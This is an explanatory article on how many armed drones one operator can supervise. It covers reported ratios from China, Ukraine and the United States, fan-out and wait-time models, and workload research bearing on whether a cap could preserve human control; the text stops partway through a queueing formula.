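# How many armed drones one operator can supervise, and whether the number could be capped

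## One operator, many armed drones: what the ratio counts

Armed drones are uncrewed vehicles that carry weapons and take instructions from people at a distance. Most fly, though some drive or sail. A small drone has usually needed its own pilot, and a large one such as the American MQ-9 Reaper needs a crew. Armed forces are now trying to have one person direct several drones, or dozens. In January 2026 Chinese state television put the number at more than 200. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how many machines one person can oversee, and their findings bear on the legal question of whether a rule could limit the number so that a person stays in control of each use of force. The answer depends on what the number counts, and the published figures measure different things.

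Here, a *platform* is one uncrewed vehicle, armed or not. An *operator* is the person who supervises platforms during a mission and can direct or stop them.

### From steering to supervising

A pilot who flies a small attack drone by hand constantly watches its camera feed and works the controls, which leaves no attention for a second drone. Under *supervisory control*, the operator sets a goal, software flies the drone toward it, and the operator monitors progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Airline pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do power station operators. One person can supervise several machines because each runs without intervention much of the time.

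Suppose software matches a shape in an armed drone's camera image to an enemy vehicle. Under *management by consent*, the system proposes an attack and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under *management by exception*, it announces the attack and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. If the operator does not answer, the drone attacks only under management by exception. An operator will seldom be too busy to answer when supervising one drone, but may often be when supervising thirty.

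A *swarm* is a group of platforms that coordinate among themselves and that a person can command as a group. Journalists use the word for almost any large drone attack. Artem Veselov, in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), distinguishes a swarm from a salvo by whether the drones coordinate. A hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are a salvo, but they would come much closer to a swarm if they exchanged information and reassigned targets after losses. By that test, Russia's attacks on Ukraine with hundreds of Shahed drones are mostly salvos. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which 117 drones struck Russian strategic air bases on June 1, 2025, was not a swarm either, because its coordination came from eighteen months of human planning.

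*Human control* over weapons is a person's ability to judge and direct a use of force. People disagree about what it requires, and officials and companies describe it differently when they discuss their own systems. In a January release, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) quoted Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, as wanting the human always to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why." The Ukrainian software company Swarmer emphasizes that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, according to To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025. The American company Shield AI emphasizes authority. Its drones act "without human intervention" while one operator retains command over the swarm, according to SOFX's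 *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms with Hivemind Software*. Understanding a system, deciding when it fires and having authority over it are different things. An operator with the authority to recall a swarm at any time could still not know which vehicle a given drone is diving at, and even one who pulls every trigger could understand little of what the software had screened out beforehand.

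### Why armed forces want fewer operators per drone

Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that an uncrewed vehicle usually needs at least one trained operator to direct it by remote control during all but the most basic tasks. Under that arrangement, an army that wants ten times as many drones in the air needs ten times as many trained pilots. Ukraine built more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, by its government's count, and faces an enemy with far more soldiers, so it can run short of pilots before it runs short of drones. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, says this shortage is why Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a single pilot to a raid by five bomber drones.

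The United States faces the same problem because the Pentagon wants to field cheap, expendable drones in large numbers. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for software to direct them. Breaking Defense reported that the software is meant to let a service member without special training give a group of vehicles broad orders by text or voice. The military would then need fewer operators and less training for each.

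There are tactical reasons too. Fewer operators have less to coordinate. Drones that exchange signals with one another at close range are harder to jam than drones that each depend on a long link to a pilot, according to To Vima. Shield AI argues that its software shortens the time between detecting a target and acting on it. But Swarmer's software raises the price of each drone, which matters to an army that loses thousands of them. A Ukrainian officer also recalled a stage at which the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network.

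### Defining the ratio

The *operator-to-platform ratio* is the ratio of operators to the platforms they supervise at one time. It is written *m*:*N*, or 1:*N* when there is a single operator. At a given moment in a mission, *m* is the number of people who are monitoring the platforms and have both the authority and a working means to direct or stop them, and *N* is the number of platforms those people are responsible for and can reach. Every part of this definition involves a choice, and it is rarely clear which choices lie behind a published figure.

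In a common Ukrainian mission that an officer described in To Vima, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. Three people run the mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without Swarmer's software, it would take nine. The ratio of people to drones is 1:3 if only the drone operator is counted, but 3:3 if the whole crew is. An army could therefore improve its reported ratio by changing someone's job title, even if the crew stayed the same size.

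Under the definition above, people who arm and launch the drones are not operators if they cannot direct or stop them afterward. Neither is a commander who could call off the attack but is not watching the drones. Analysts are harder to classify, because an analyst who studies the video and tells the operator which shape is a tank does a good part of the judging but cannot stop the drones. It is fairest to leave analysts out of *m* and report their number next to it, because 1:10 with four analysts is a different arrangement from 1:10 with none.

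Operators may also have another job. The US Air Force plans to have pilots of crewed jets direct drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft while flying and fighting in their own aircraft. In *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reported a warning about this from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer. Speaking of military operators in general, Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming them in real time. A fighter pilot directing two drones has the same 1:2 ratio as a soldier at a desk directing two, because the ratio doesn't count the pilot's work of flying and fighting.

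The ratio also depends on which drones are counted. A drone can be in its launch tube, in the air waiting for a task, on its way to a target, or present only in a simulator. It may carry a bomb, a camera, a jammer or nothing. In the Ukrainian mission only two of the three drones have bombs, so the ratio for armed drones is 1:2. Counting every drone in flight makes sense if the concern is the operator's attention, since an unarmed scout can require as much of it as a bomber. If the concern is how many drones could kill someone, it makes sense to count only the armed ones. Neither count should include drones still in the launcher, and simulated drones should be listed separately.

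A drone that nobody can reach should not count as supervised. If a crew launches fifty drones on fixed routes and cannot redirect them, its ratio after launch is not 1:50, because the crew no longer supervises any of them. The same rule applies to swarms that their makers advertise as able to keep working under jamming. When the link drops, *N* falls to zero, even though all the drones may still be in the air.

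The period over which drones are counted matters as much. Suppose an operator launches one drone every fifteen minutes and each flies for forty-five. Once the routine has settled, three are in the air at any moment, but the operator launches thirty-two over an eight-hour shift. Both "1:3" and "one operator, thirty-two drones" would be true of that shift. An average can understate the load. An operator who has twelve drones for ten minutes of an hour and two for the other fifty averages fewer than four. Things are likely to go wrong during the ten minutes with twelve, so the peak is the figure to ask for, along with how long it lasted.

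Last, several operators may share a pool of drones, which engineers write as *m*:*N*. Five operators sharing twenty drones can handle simultaneous demands better than one operator with four, although both ratios reduce to 1:4. Suppose each drone needs a person's attention a tenth of the time, independently of the rest, and a person can attend to only one drone at once. An operator alone with four drones will have two or more needing attention together about 5.2 percent of the time. Five operators sharing twenty will have more drones needing attention than operators only about 1.1 percent of the time, because whoever is free takes the next one. The advantage shrinks when many drones need attention together, as they would if the enemy jammed the whole group. An operator who takes over an unfamiliar drone must also first find out what it is doing. Sharing drones can also make it unclear, after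 a bad strike, who was supervising the drone that made it.

### What the reported figures count

The highest figure comes from a program on China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in a review of Chinese military news for the Asia Society, date it to January 20, 2026. The program covered a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports the program's central claim that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched together from several vehicles. The claim doesn't establish that one person controlled that many in the test, and the footage showed more than one researcher watching the status of multiple drones on a screen. Only some of the drones in the swarm would attack, while others would scout, jam or act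 as decoys. The university had trained the swarm's software in simulators and real flights. Rediff's account doesn't mention any drone releasing a weapon.

The trade site DroneXL made the claim stronger by writing that a single soldier "controlled" more than 200 drones. But the same article described the soldier as setting objectives and monitoring status while algorithms handle flight paths, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. If the automation failed in mid-mission, no human could take over 200 flight paths. DroneXL also wrote that the test had almost certainly taken place under controlled conditions, with coordinates mapped in advance. That is a reasonable guess, given what state broadcasters choose to air. On this reading, 1:200 means that one person can give orders to 200 drones as a group, and it is not evidence that anyone could judge 200 attacks.

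On March 25, 2026, CCTV showed a second system, Atlas, made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports the company's claim that one person can control a swarm of 96. According to Report.az's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system*, one launch vehicle holds 48 drones and one command vehicle can control up to 96, or two full launchers. The company's figure is the hardware's capacity, and it doesn't count the people who drive and load the vehicles.

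The Atlas broadcast did include an attack, at a test range with three similar-looking targets. According to Army Recognition's *China's new Atlas drone swarm system demonstrates how algorithm-driven warfare becomes operational*, the system scouted the targets, identified the intended one, a command vehicle, and launched drones that locked on in flight and completed the strike. The operator's role is much less clear. The shot list in CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) includes a shot of the Atlas operator working, between shots of launches and screens. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes Atlas as handling the whole chain on its own, including the choice of target. If that is accurate, the operator may have approved the strike, had a chance to veto it, or only watched, and the ratio would be the same in each case. Hosford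 also quotes the engineers' boast that the drones can complete the mission "even with zero signal," in which case the operator supervises none of them under the definition above.

Gamera, an American design, has a lower ratio and much bigger aircraft. Swarm Aero presented the aircraft, which has a wingspan of about 22 meters, in September 2026 as a candidate to succeed the Reaper. Łysoń (2026), in *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów. Gamera chce zastąpić legendarne wojskowe uzbrojenie*, reports that one operator would manage up to 35 of them at once through Legion, the company's command software. The operator would set the mission's goals, and Legion would assign tasks and coordinate the aircraft. The company is still building the first prototype and plans to fly it in 2027, so 1:35 is a design target. One operator used Legion to coordinate various air and sea platforms at the US Navy's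 FLEX 2026 exercise, which is some evidence for the software, but Łysoń doesn't mention any weapons release there.

The ratio also leaves out how much the aircraft can carry. Each Gamera would have seven mounting points for weapons or sensors and carry more than 1,270 kilograms, including large cruise missiles. One operator with 35 of them would have 245 mounting points and a total load of over 44 tonnes. A soldier with 200 small drones, many of them scouts and decoys, could well command less explosive than that, so a ratio of 1:35 is not necessarily more cautious than 1:200.

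The Pentagon's own program gives no *N*. The software under development for its $100 million prize is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which DIU describes as a layer that turns a commander's intent, from voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can execute. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the software lets a single operator direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and that the department will publish the results of the challenge when it ends. The department's November 19, 2026 announcement of the program's progress doesn't give the size of the group or mention weapons release. The operator's job is to "task, manage and understand" the vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites sources who said that OpenAI's technology would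 only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in targeting.

Companies often say that "a single operator" can control a group of drones without saying how many. Thales, the French defense company, does this for SwarmMaster. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* covers the system's flight trials. Shield AI does the same for its work on LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modeled on the Iranian Shahed. US forces have already used LUCAS in combat against Iran, but this isn't evidence that one operator can control a group of them, because the swarm software is a later addition. In May, Shield AI was expecting an operational demonstration of the software in the autumn (Breaking Defense, 2026).

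The combat evidence comes from Ukraine, where the numbers are small. The officer in To Vima typically uses Swarmer's software with three drones. Other units have used it with as many as eight, and the company has tested it with 25 and was preparing a test with more than 100. Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer's unit alone had used it more than a hundred times. Analysts told the Journal that this was the first known routine use of swarms in combat. Nearly a year later, Veselov still described Ukrainian deployments as tactical in scale. The five bombers of Lasar's Group fall in the same range. These combat figures are less than a tenth of the Chinese claim, and they come from a war in which the enemy jams radio links and shoots back.

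In these missions the drones drop bombs on people. The operator gives them a zone in which to look for an enemy position, and the command to engage when the reconnaissance drone spots it. The officer's description, as printed, fits two procedures. The operator may wait for the sighting and then order the attack, which would be close to management by consent. Or the operator may order the attack beforehand, on whatever position the drones find in that zone, and so approve a place and a kind of target before anyone has seen the target itself. In both procedures, software selects which bomber drops and when, and the ratio is 1:3.

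## Fan-out: estimating capacity from how long a drone can be left alone

In the early 2000s, Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, developed an estimate of how many robots one person could run, which they called *fan-out*. Their paper, *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, bases the estimate on two lengths of time. *Neglect time* is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up. In 2026, researchers were still using fan-out to choose the size of drone fleets.

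### From attention to a number of drones

Suppose an armed drone can patrol for ten minutes by itself and then needs one minute of the operator's time, perhaps for a new route. It takes up one minute in every eleven, or an eleventh of the operator's attention, so eleven such drones take up all of it. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, one drone's share of the operator is IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out (FO) is the number of such shares that make up a whole operator:

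FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the drone the operator has just finished with. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains NT / IT as the number of other robots the operator can visit while that one runs alone. In the example, the operator can make ten one-minute visits in ten minutes and get back to the first drone just as it needs help.

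The formula can also be used to check the ratios that armed forces and companies report. The three drones of the Ukrainian trench mission need a neglect time only twice as long as the interaction time. For one person to look after the 200 drones in the Chinese figure individually, each would have to run alone for 199 times as long as the operator spends on it. That is about 33 minutes if each visit takes ten seconds, and more than three hours if each takes a minute. The Chinese figure is therefore plausible mainly if the operator gives orders to the whole group, since the effort then need not grow with the size of the swarm.

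The formula holds only under conditions that few missions meet. The drones must be identical, so that one pair of times describes them all. They must also be independent, which for Crandall and colleagues means that no robot can do another's job or depends on another's performance. The operator must notice immediately when a drone needs help, and two drones must never request help at the same time.

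Under Crandall and colleagues' test for mixed teams, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to visit all the others. If a scout needs attention every two minutes and each bomber takes a minute of the operator's time, the test allows only two bombers, however long the bombers can run alone. The test is stricter than it needs to be, because an operator could return to the scout between bombers. Still, one drone that needs frequent attention can use up much of the capacity that a fleet's average suggests.

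Olsen and Goodrich also warned that interaction time rises with the number of robots. An operator has to choose which robot to help and work out what it is doing before planning a solution and giving the instruction. With more robots, the choice takes longer and the operator has more to remember. If each additional drone adds only three seconds to every one-minute visit, the capacity in the example falls from eleven to eight.

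Fan-out also depends on the "acceptable level" of performance, which someone has to choose. In a simulated maze, Crandall and colleagues found that robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of capacity after 30 seconds without attention, while robots that needed instructions at each junction had dropped to zero or close to it. A designer who required 50 percent would have to send the operator back to the waypoint robots sooner, and fan-out would fall. A designer could also raise neglect time without improving anything, because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a slower robot takes longer to get into trouble.

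For an armed drone, fan-out could depend heavily on the choice of standard. If the drone only has to stay on course, its neglect time might be ten minutes. If the operator has to know what it is about to attack, neglect time might shrink to seconds once the drone starts looking for targets. The second standard would give a much smaller fan-out, and only that estimate would have much to do with human control.

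### Adding the time that drones spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added *wait time* (WT), the time a drone needing attention goes without it. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell attributed the second delay to a loss of *situation awareness*, which is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of it and anticipation of what comes next.

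A cap that gives each operator fewer drones would shorten the delay from queuing, but it may not shorten the delay from lost awareness. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier research in which awareness also declined when people had too little to do, because they became bored and complacent.

Their revised formula adds both delays to the interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits two minutes for attention, fan-out falls to 10 / (1 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3. The operator can handle four drones instead of eleven, although the drones are no less capable and each visit still takes a minute.

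This version, however, treats every minute of waiting as if the operator had spent it on the waiting drone. That is reasonable for an unnoticed problem, because the operator is losing time that could have gone into fixing it. But while a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already includes that work as interaction time, so it counts queueing twice. Four drones that each run for ten minutes, wait for two and get one minute of attention would keep the operator busy for only 4 minutes in every 13, or 31 percent of the time. That is far below the 70 percent level above which performance deteriorates in studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

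Wait time also depends on the number of drones, which the formula is supposed to find. This example treats the ten minutes and the one minute as averages, with actual times varying at random (exponentially, as in the standard queueing model), and assumes the operator notices everything. With eleven drones, each would wait in the queue for about 2.1 minutes, and the formula would give a capacity of 4.2. With four drones, the wait would be 19 seconds and the capacity 8.6. The number of drones and the formula's answer match between six and seven. An analyst who measured waiting with eleven drones would therefore report about half the capacity of one who measured it with four. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

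### Twelve people and four strike drones

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defenses. Nine were serving officers or members of an officer training corps, and nine had experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time so that a whole strike would fit into a session.

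The drones took off with routes and targets already assigned, and flew themselves. Participants watched for trouble, such as a new threat on a drone's route, changed the plan where necessary, and answered questions from a simulated superior in a chat window. They worked at four levels of automation, with three people at each:

- **Manual:** a table of times and targets, with a column for the next expected action.
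- **Passive:** the same information as a color-coded timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, plus software that highlighted future moments when several drones would need the operator at once and suggested how to reschedule them.
- **Super-active:** the timeline, plus management by exception. The software armed and fired the weapons once a drone met preset conditions, unless the participant used a 30-second window to veto the action.

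The first three groups had to arm and fire the weapons themselves.

Unnoticed problems accounted for most of the delay, averaging 263.7 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 81.5 seconds for interactions. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire, leaving a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting in sessions with 7 events and 72 percent in those with 13. These percentages count interaction time as waiting because a drone's problem continues while the operator works out what to do. If interaction time is excluded, the averages suggest that unnoticed problems made up nearly nine-tenths of the waiting.

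Cummings and Mitchell then put the delays from the busier sessions into both formulas. Including wait time reduced the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was 36 percent under management by exception, even though the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected.

That 36 percent measures lost time, not whether the attacks were right. A drone that fires at the wrong target on schedule loses no time waiting, so an operator who lets every attack through would seem to have spare capacity. This is a concern because Cummings and Mitchell's companion paper on the experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reports that participants under management by exception showed evidence of automation bias, a tendency to rely on the software without checking it.

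The active aid, which was meant to relieve the operator, made interactions shorter than they were with the table or the plain timeline. But in the busy sessions its users had as much queueing as people with the manual table, and significantly more queueing and unnoticed waiting than people under management by exception. Participants could ask to postpone a strike, with better odds the earlier they asked, and the software kept pointing out future conflicts that a postponement might solve. Each suggestion dealt with one conflict but sometimes created another later in the schedule. In quiet moments, participants became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Large queues then formed late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan came due together. The original formula would not have predicted these queues, because a shorter interaction time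 can only raise its capacity estimate.

Each group had only three people, so one unusually slow participant could skew a group's results. Because each person used only one aid, the effect of the aid is also hard to separate from the abilities of the people who used it. The standard deviation of unnoticed waiting was almost as large as its average, and the differences in it across all four levels were not statistically significant. The comparison between quiet and busy sessions is more reliable because every participant did both. Queueing and unnoticed waiting both rose with the number of events, and chance alone would seldom produce increases that large.

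Cummings and Mitchell also measured unnoticed problems indirectly. They used mouse clicks and time stamps to infer when a participant was not engaged in any task, and counted any problem that existed then as unnoticed. A participant who had seen the problem and was thinking about it could therefore have counted as unaware. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the capacities are calculations that nobody tested with three drones or six. The experiment reasonably supports the conclusion that unnoticed problems can cause far more delay than queues do, but its percentages are too uncertain to write into a rule.

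### Predictions against observed performance

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), Crandall and Cummings had twelve participants send two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. Participants lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something on video. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then leveled off. But teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on the value of a robot relative to an object.

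The original formula gave a different answer for each team size measured. People with only two robots interrupted robots that could have carried on, which shortened the measured neglect times and lowered the fan-out estimate. People with eight left each one alone for longer. Only the measurements from teams of six and eight produced an estimate in the right range, so an experimenter would have needed to test a team at least as large as the true capacity to estimate it correctly. The wait-time formula gave steadier answers, but they were too low, as one would expect if it counts queueing twice. Crandall and Cummings tried two other methods, and none of the four consistently predicted the observed range.

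An estimate that is too low is a safer basis for a limit on armed drones than one that is too high, but a military that could show its operators managing six drones well would have good grounds to reject a limit of three. Whether they managed well would depend on how performance was scored. Crandall and Cummings added one point for each object and subtracted one for a lost robot. If a mistaken attack counted as much as a hundred missed targets, the best team could be far smaller, even with the same people and machines.

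### Why published estimates run from one vehicle to twelve

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, collected earlier experiments and recorded the largest number of vehicles an operator had controlled effectively in each. They divided the work into three jobs: keeping the vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission and its payload. Software kept the vehicles stable in every case, and the table shows who did the other two jobs. "Consent" and "exception" are short for management by consent and management by exception.

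| What the operator supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no added help | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Person | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Person | Consent | 2 |
| Simulated drones with decision aids | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Consent | Consent | 4 |
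| Strike drones attacking air defenses | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Software | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Air traffic | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software | Consent | 12 |

One operator can supervise more vehicles as automation increases, above all in navigation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate the jump from five vehicles to eight or more with management by exception in navigation or in mission decisions. But the operators with twelve missiles still managed by consent at the mission level, while software did all the navigating. So a high ratio of vehicles to operators does not necessarily mean that people have given up approving decisions. However, the missiles flew fast and one way, which left little time or fuel for anything beyond setting broad goals, so twelve of them are not comparable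 to twelve drones that circle over a town looking for something to attack.

The experiments also had different standards of success. In most of them, expert observers judged whether the operators had performed acceptably. All took place in simulators, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterward, from studies that had other purposes. In the experiment on combat aircraft, operators grew so used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals that they attacked more things that were not targets. The designers had tried four, six and eight aircraft and settled on four. For strike drones, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe a model that combined fuel, missed targets and delays into one penalty score. In that model, the best number was two to four, and performance was significantly worse beyond about five.

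Even with the same interface, fan-out can vary tenfold depending on the machine and its surroundings. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave each participant 18 simulated robots to search a maze and counted how many were active on average. Robots that stopped at every obstacle had a fan-out of 1.46 in a cluttered maze. Robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles reached 5.11 there, and 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so participants could not keep even one robot active all the time. Olsen and Wood also found that measuring a robot's neglect time without a user gave figures that were much too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot.

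All of these studies are old, and software has improved since. A drone that can replan its own route will have a longer neglect time than older drones, so the formula will correctly give a higher number. A recent experiment suggests that operators may lose track of what their drones are doing as that number rises. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used fan-out to calculate a theoretical fleet size, then had six experienced drone pilots supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that inspected buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the fleet above a miniature three-dimensional city. At intervals the experimenters froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing and which were about to stop.

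The pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 on questions about their drones when they had 5, 0.63 when they had 10 and 0.61 when they had 15. Each drone covered about 40 inspection points in a fleet of 5 and 32 in a fleet of 15, so the fleet's total rose from roughly 200 points to 480. The usual test of fan-out is to add vehicles until performance stops improving, and by that test 15 drones had not yet reached the limit. But most of the loss in the pilots' knowledge of their drones had happened by 10. Six pilots are too few to establish either limit, and these drones carried cameras rather than weapons. Still, a commander who counts completed tasks and a lawyer who asks whether the operator knew what was going on could draw opposite conclusions from this trial about whether the fleet was too big.

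### Drones that cooperate, or that all need help at once

When drones work together, the formula can be wrong in either direction. Crandall and colleagues asked 24 people to manage three robots that were looking for goals in a maze, where any robot could collect any goal. In the most complex mazes, teams made up wholly or mostly of the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Participants had stationed the robots in different areas and ignored those with no goal nearby. In the model, a robot standing still has used up its neglect time and needs attention, but these participants kept idle robots in reserve without needing to attend to them.

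Cooperation can also make a team of drones harder to leave alone than a single drone. In the Ukrainian trench mission, the two bombers depend on the reconnaissance drone to find the target, so they may have nothing to attack if it fails. Suppose each of three drones needs help at random, once every ten minutes on average, and the mission stops whenever any of them does. The mission will then stop every 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average, so the operator can leave the team alone for only about a third as long as a single drone.

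The formula does worst when all the drones need help at once. In the original example, the enemy might jam satellite navigation over all eleven drones, so that they all need a new instruction at the same moment. If each instruction takes a minute, the last drone waits ten minutes and the average wait is five. If a drone can circle safely for only four minutes, the operator will rescue four of the eleven. But if this happens once in a long mission, the average neglect time hardly changes, so the formula still gives a capacity of eleven.

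Such a coincidence might be rare enough to ignore in a warehouse or a building inspection. But in war, an opponent who knows that one person is supervising eleven drones has every reason to cause it. Fan-out is an average, so a limit based on it would keep the operator in control during ordinary stretches of a mission but could fail during an attack. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out into a dynamic model that predicts an operator's workload, which is closer to what a commander would need to know when the jamming starts.

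## Workload and the cost of switching attention

Fan-out counts a minute spent rerouting a drone the same as a minute spent deciding whether a truck carries soldiers or farm workers, although the second task is far harder. *Workload*, the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity, includes that difference. A rule that limited workload instead of the number of drones could take into account harder missions and better software. But someone would have to measure workload during a mission and know how much is too much.

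### Workload, busy time and the number of drones

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of workload. According to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, some mean the demands of the task, while others mean the effort a person makes to meet them, the person's performance, or the body's signs of strain. These do not always change together. For example, an operator who is working as hard as possible may perform perfectly, then fail when one more drone needs help.

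*Utilization*, the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task, is easier to define. But an operator who spends 50 minutes of an hour clicking through routine acknowledgments has a utilization of 83 percent and may find the work easy. Another may spend the hour before a strike watching a doorway on a video feed to see whether a child comes out. If software counts only clicks, that operator's utilization is close to zero.

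The number of drones is a poor guide to workload unless the job stays the same. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, gave experienced military drone operators two jobs in a simulated control room. In one, five operators only monitored the health of the aircraft. They began with five aircraft, using a paper checklist to compare 13 readings per aircraft with the permitted ranges. Each aircraft took five minutes to check, and the operators could not imagine coping with a sixth. When software flagged abnormal readings and all the aircraft appeared on one screen, operators spotted most faults within about five seconds, even with ten aircraft. With a single health icon per aircraft on a map, they could monitor 15 to 17.

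Porat and colleagues then added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. Operators could now nearly always trace a fault to its source in under five minutes, compared with 13 on average before, but the number of aircraft they could monitor fell to ten because they gave more attention to finding causes. A display that helped operators understand what an armed drone was about to attack might have the same effect, so a high ratio of aircraft to operators does not prove that an interface is good.

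Controlling missions was much harder than monitoring the aircraft's health. Ten operators each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Eight events occurred in four minutes, never two at once, yet seven of the ten operators gave up before the end. In a later test, with better tools and only a building to watch, single operators with three aircraft missed 3 percent of the vehicles that entered or left, compared with 1 percent for teams of three. With four video feeds, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one feed. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could monitor about 15 aircraft but control the missions of no more than three. The groups were small, and the five operators who monitored aircraft repeated the test with each new display, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Still, with a fivefold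 difference between the two limits, one cap could hardly suit both jobs.

Workload may depend less on the number of aircraft than on how often something comes up that needs a person, a view that *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) attributes to a NASA working group. Such problems can increase faster than the number of drones, since going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs that could conflict from three to fifteen. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones manageable but had more difficulty with more than six, mainly because the drones' tasks affected one another.

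A workload limit would need a measure that works during the mission and that a commander cannot simply dispute. The best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate things like mental demand and effort. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that people fill it in afterward, which makes it unsuitable for adjusting a mission in progress. Experimenters can also give people a minor extra task and time their answers, since slower answers suggest less spare capacity, but in a real attack the extra task would add to the load. Instruments can record heart rate, brain activity and pupil size continuously. But a wider pupil is a sign of greater effort, and an operator who is trying harder may still be judging targets well.

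Utilization, or busy time, is the most practical measure because the control station's log can supply much of the data. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, used it as a real-time proxy for workload. In their experiment with 74 people, vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier. A limit would still need a threshold. *Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* proposes scoring an operator's load from 0 to 1 and giving a warning at 0.8. A score of 1 is the most an operator can manage without causing an accident, but that point is hard to determine for a given person on a given mission.

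### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

According to the threshold researchers cite most often, an operator's performance deteriorates when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, trace the figure to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who modeled an air traffic controller's work as a queue in which requests wait while the controller deals with them one at a time. In Schmidt's results, the average delay rose rapidly as utilization went from 65 to 75 percent.

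Delays grow like this in any queue where requests arrive at random. In the simplest model, with ρ for utilization and *s* for the average time that a request takes, the average wait is:

wait = *s* × ρ / (1 − ρ)

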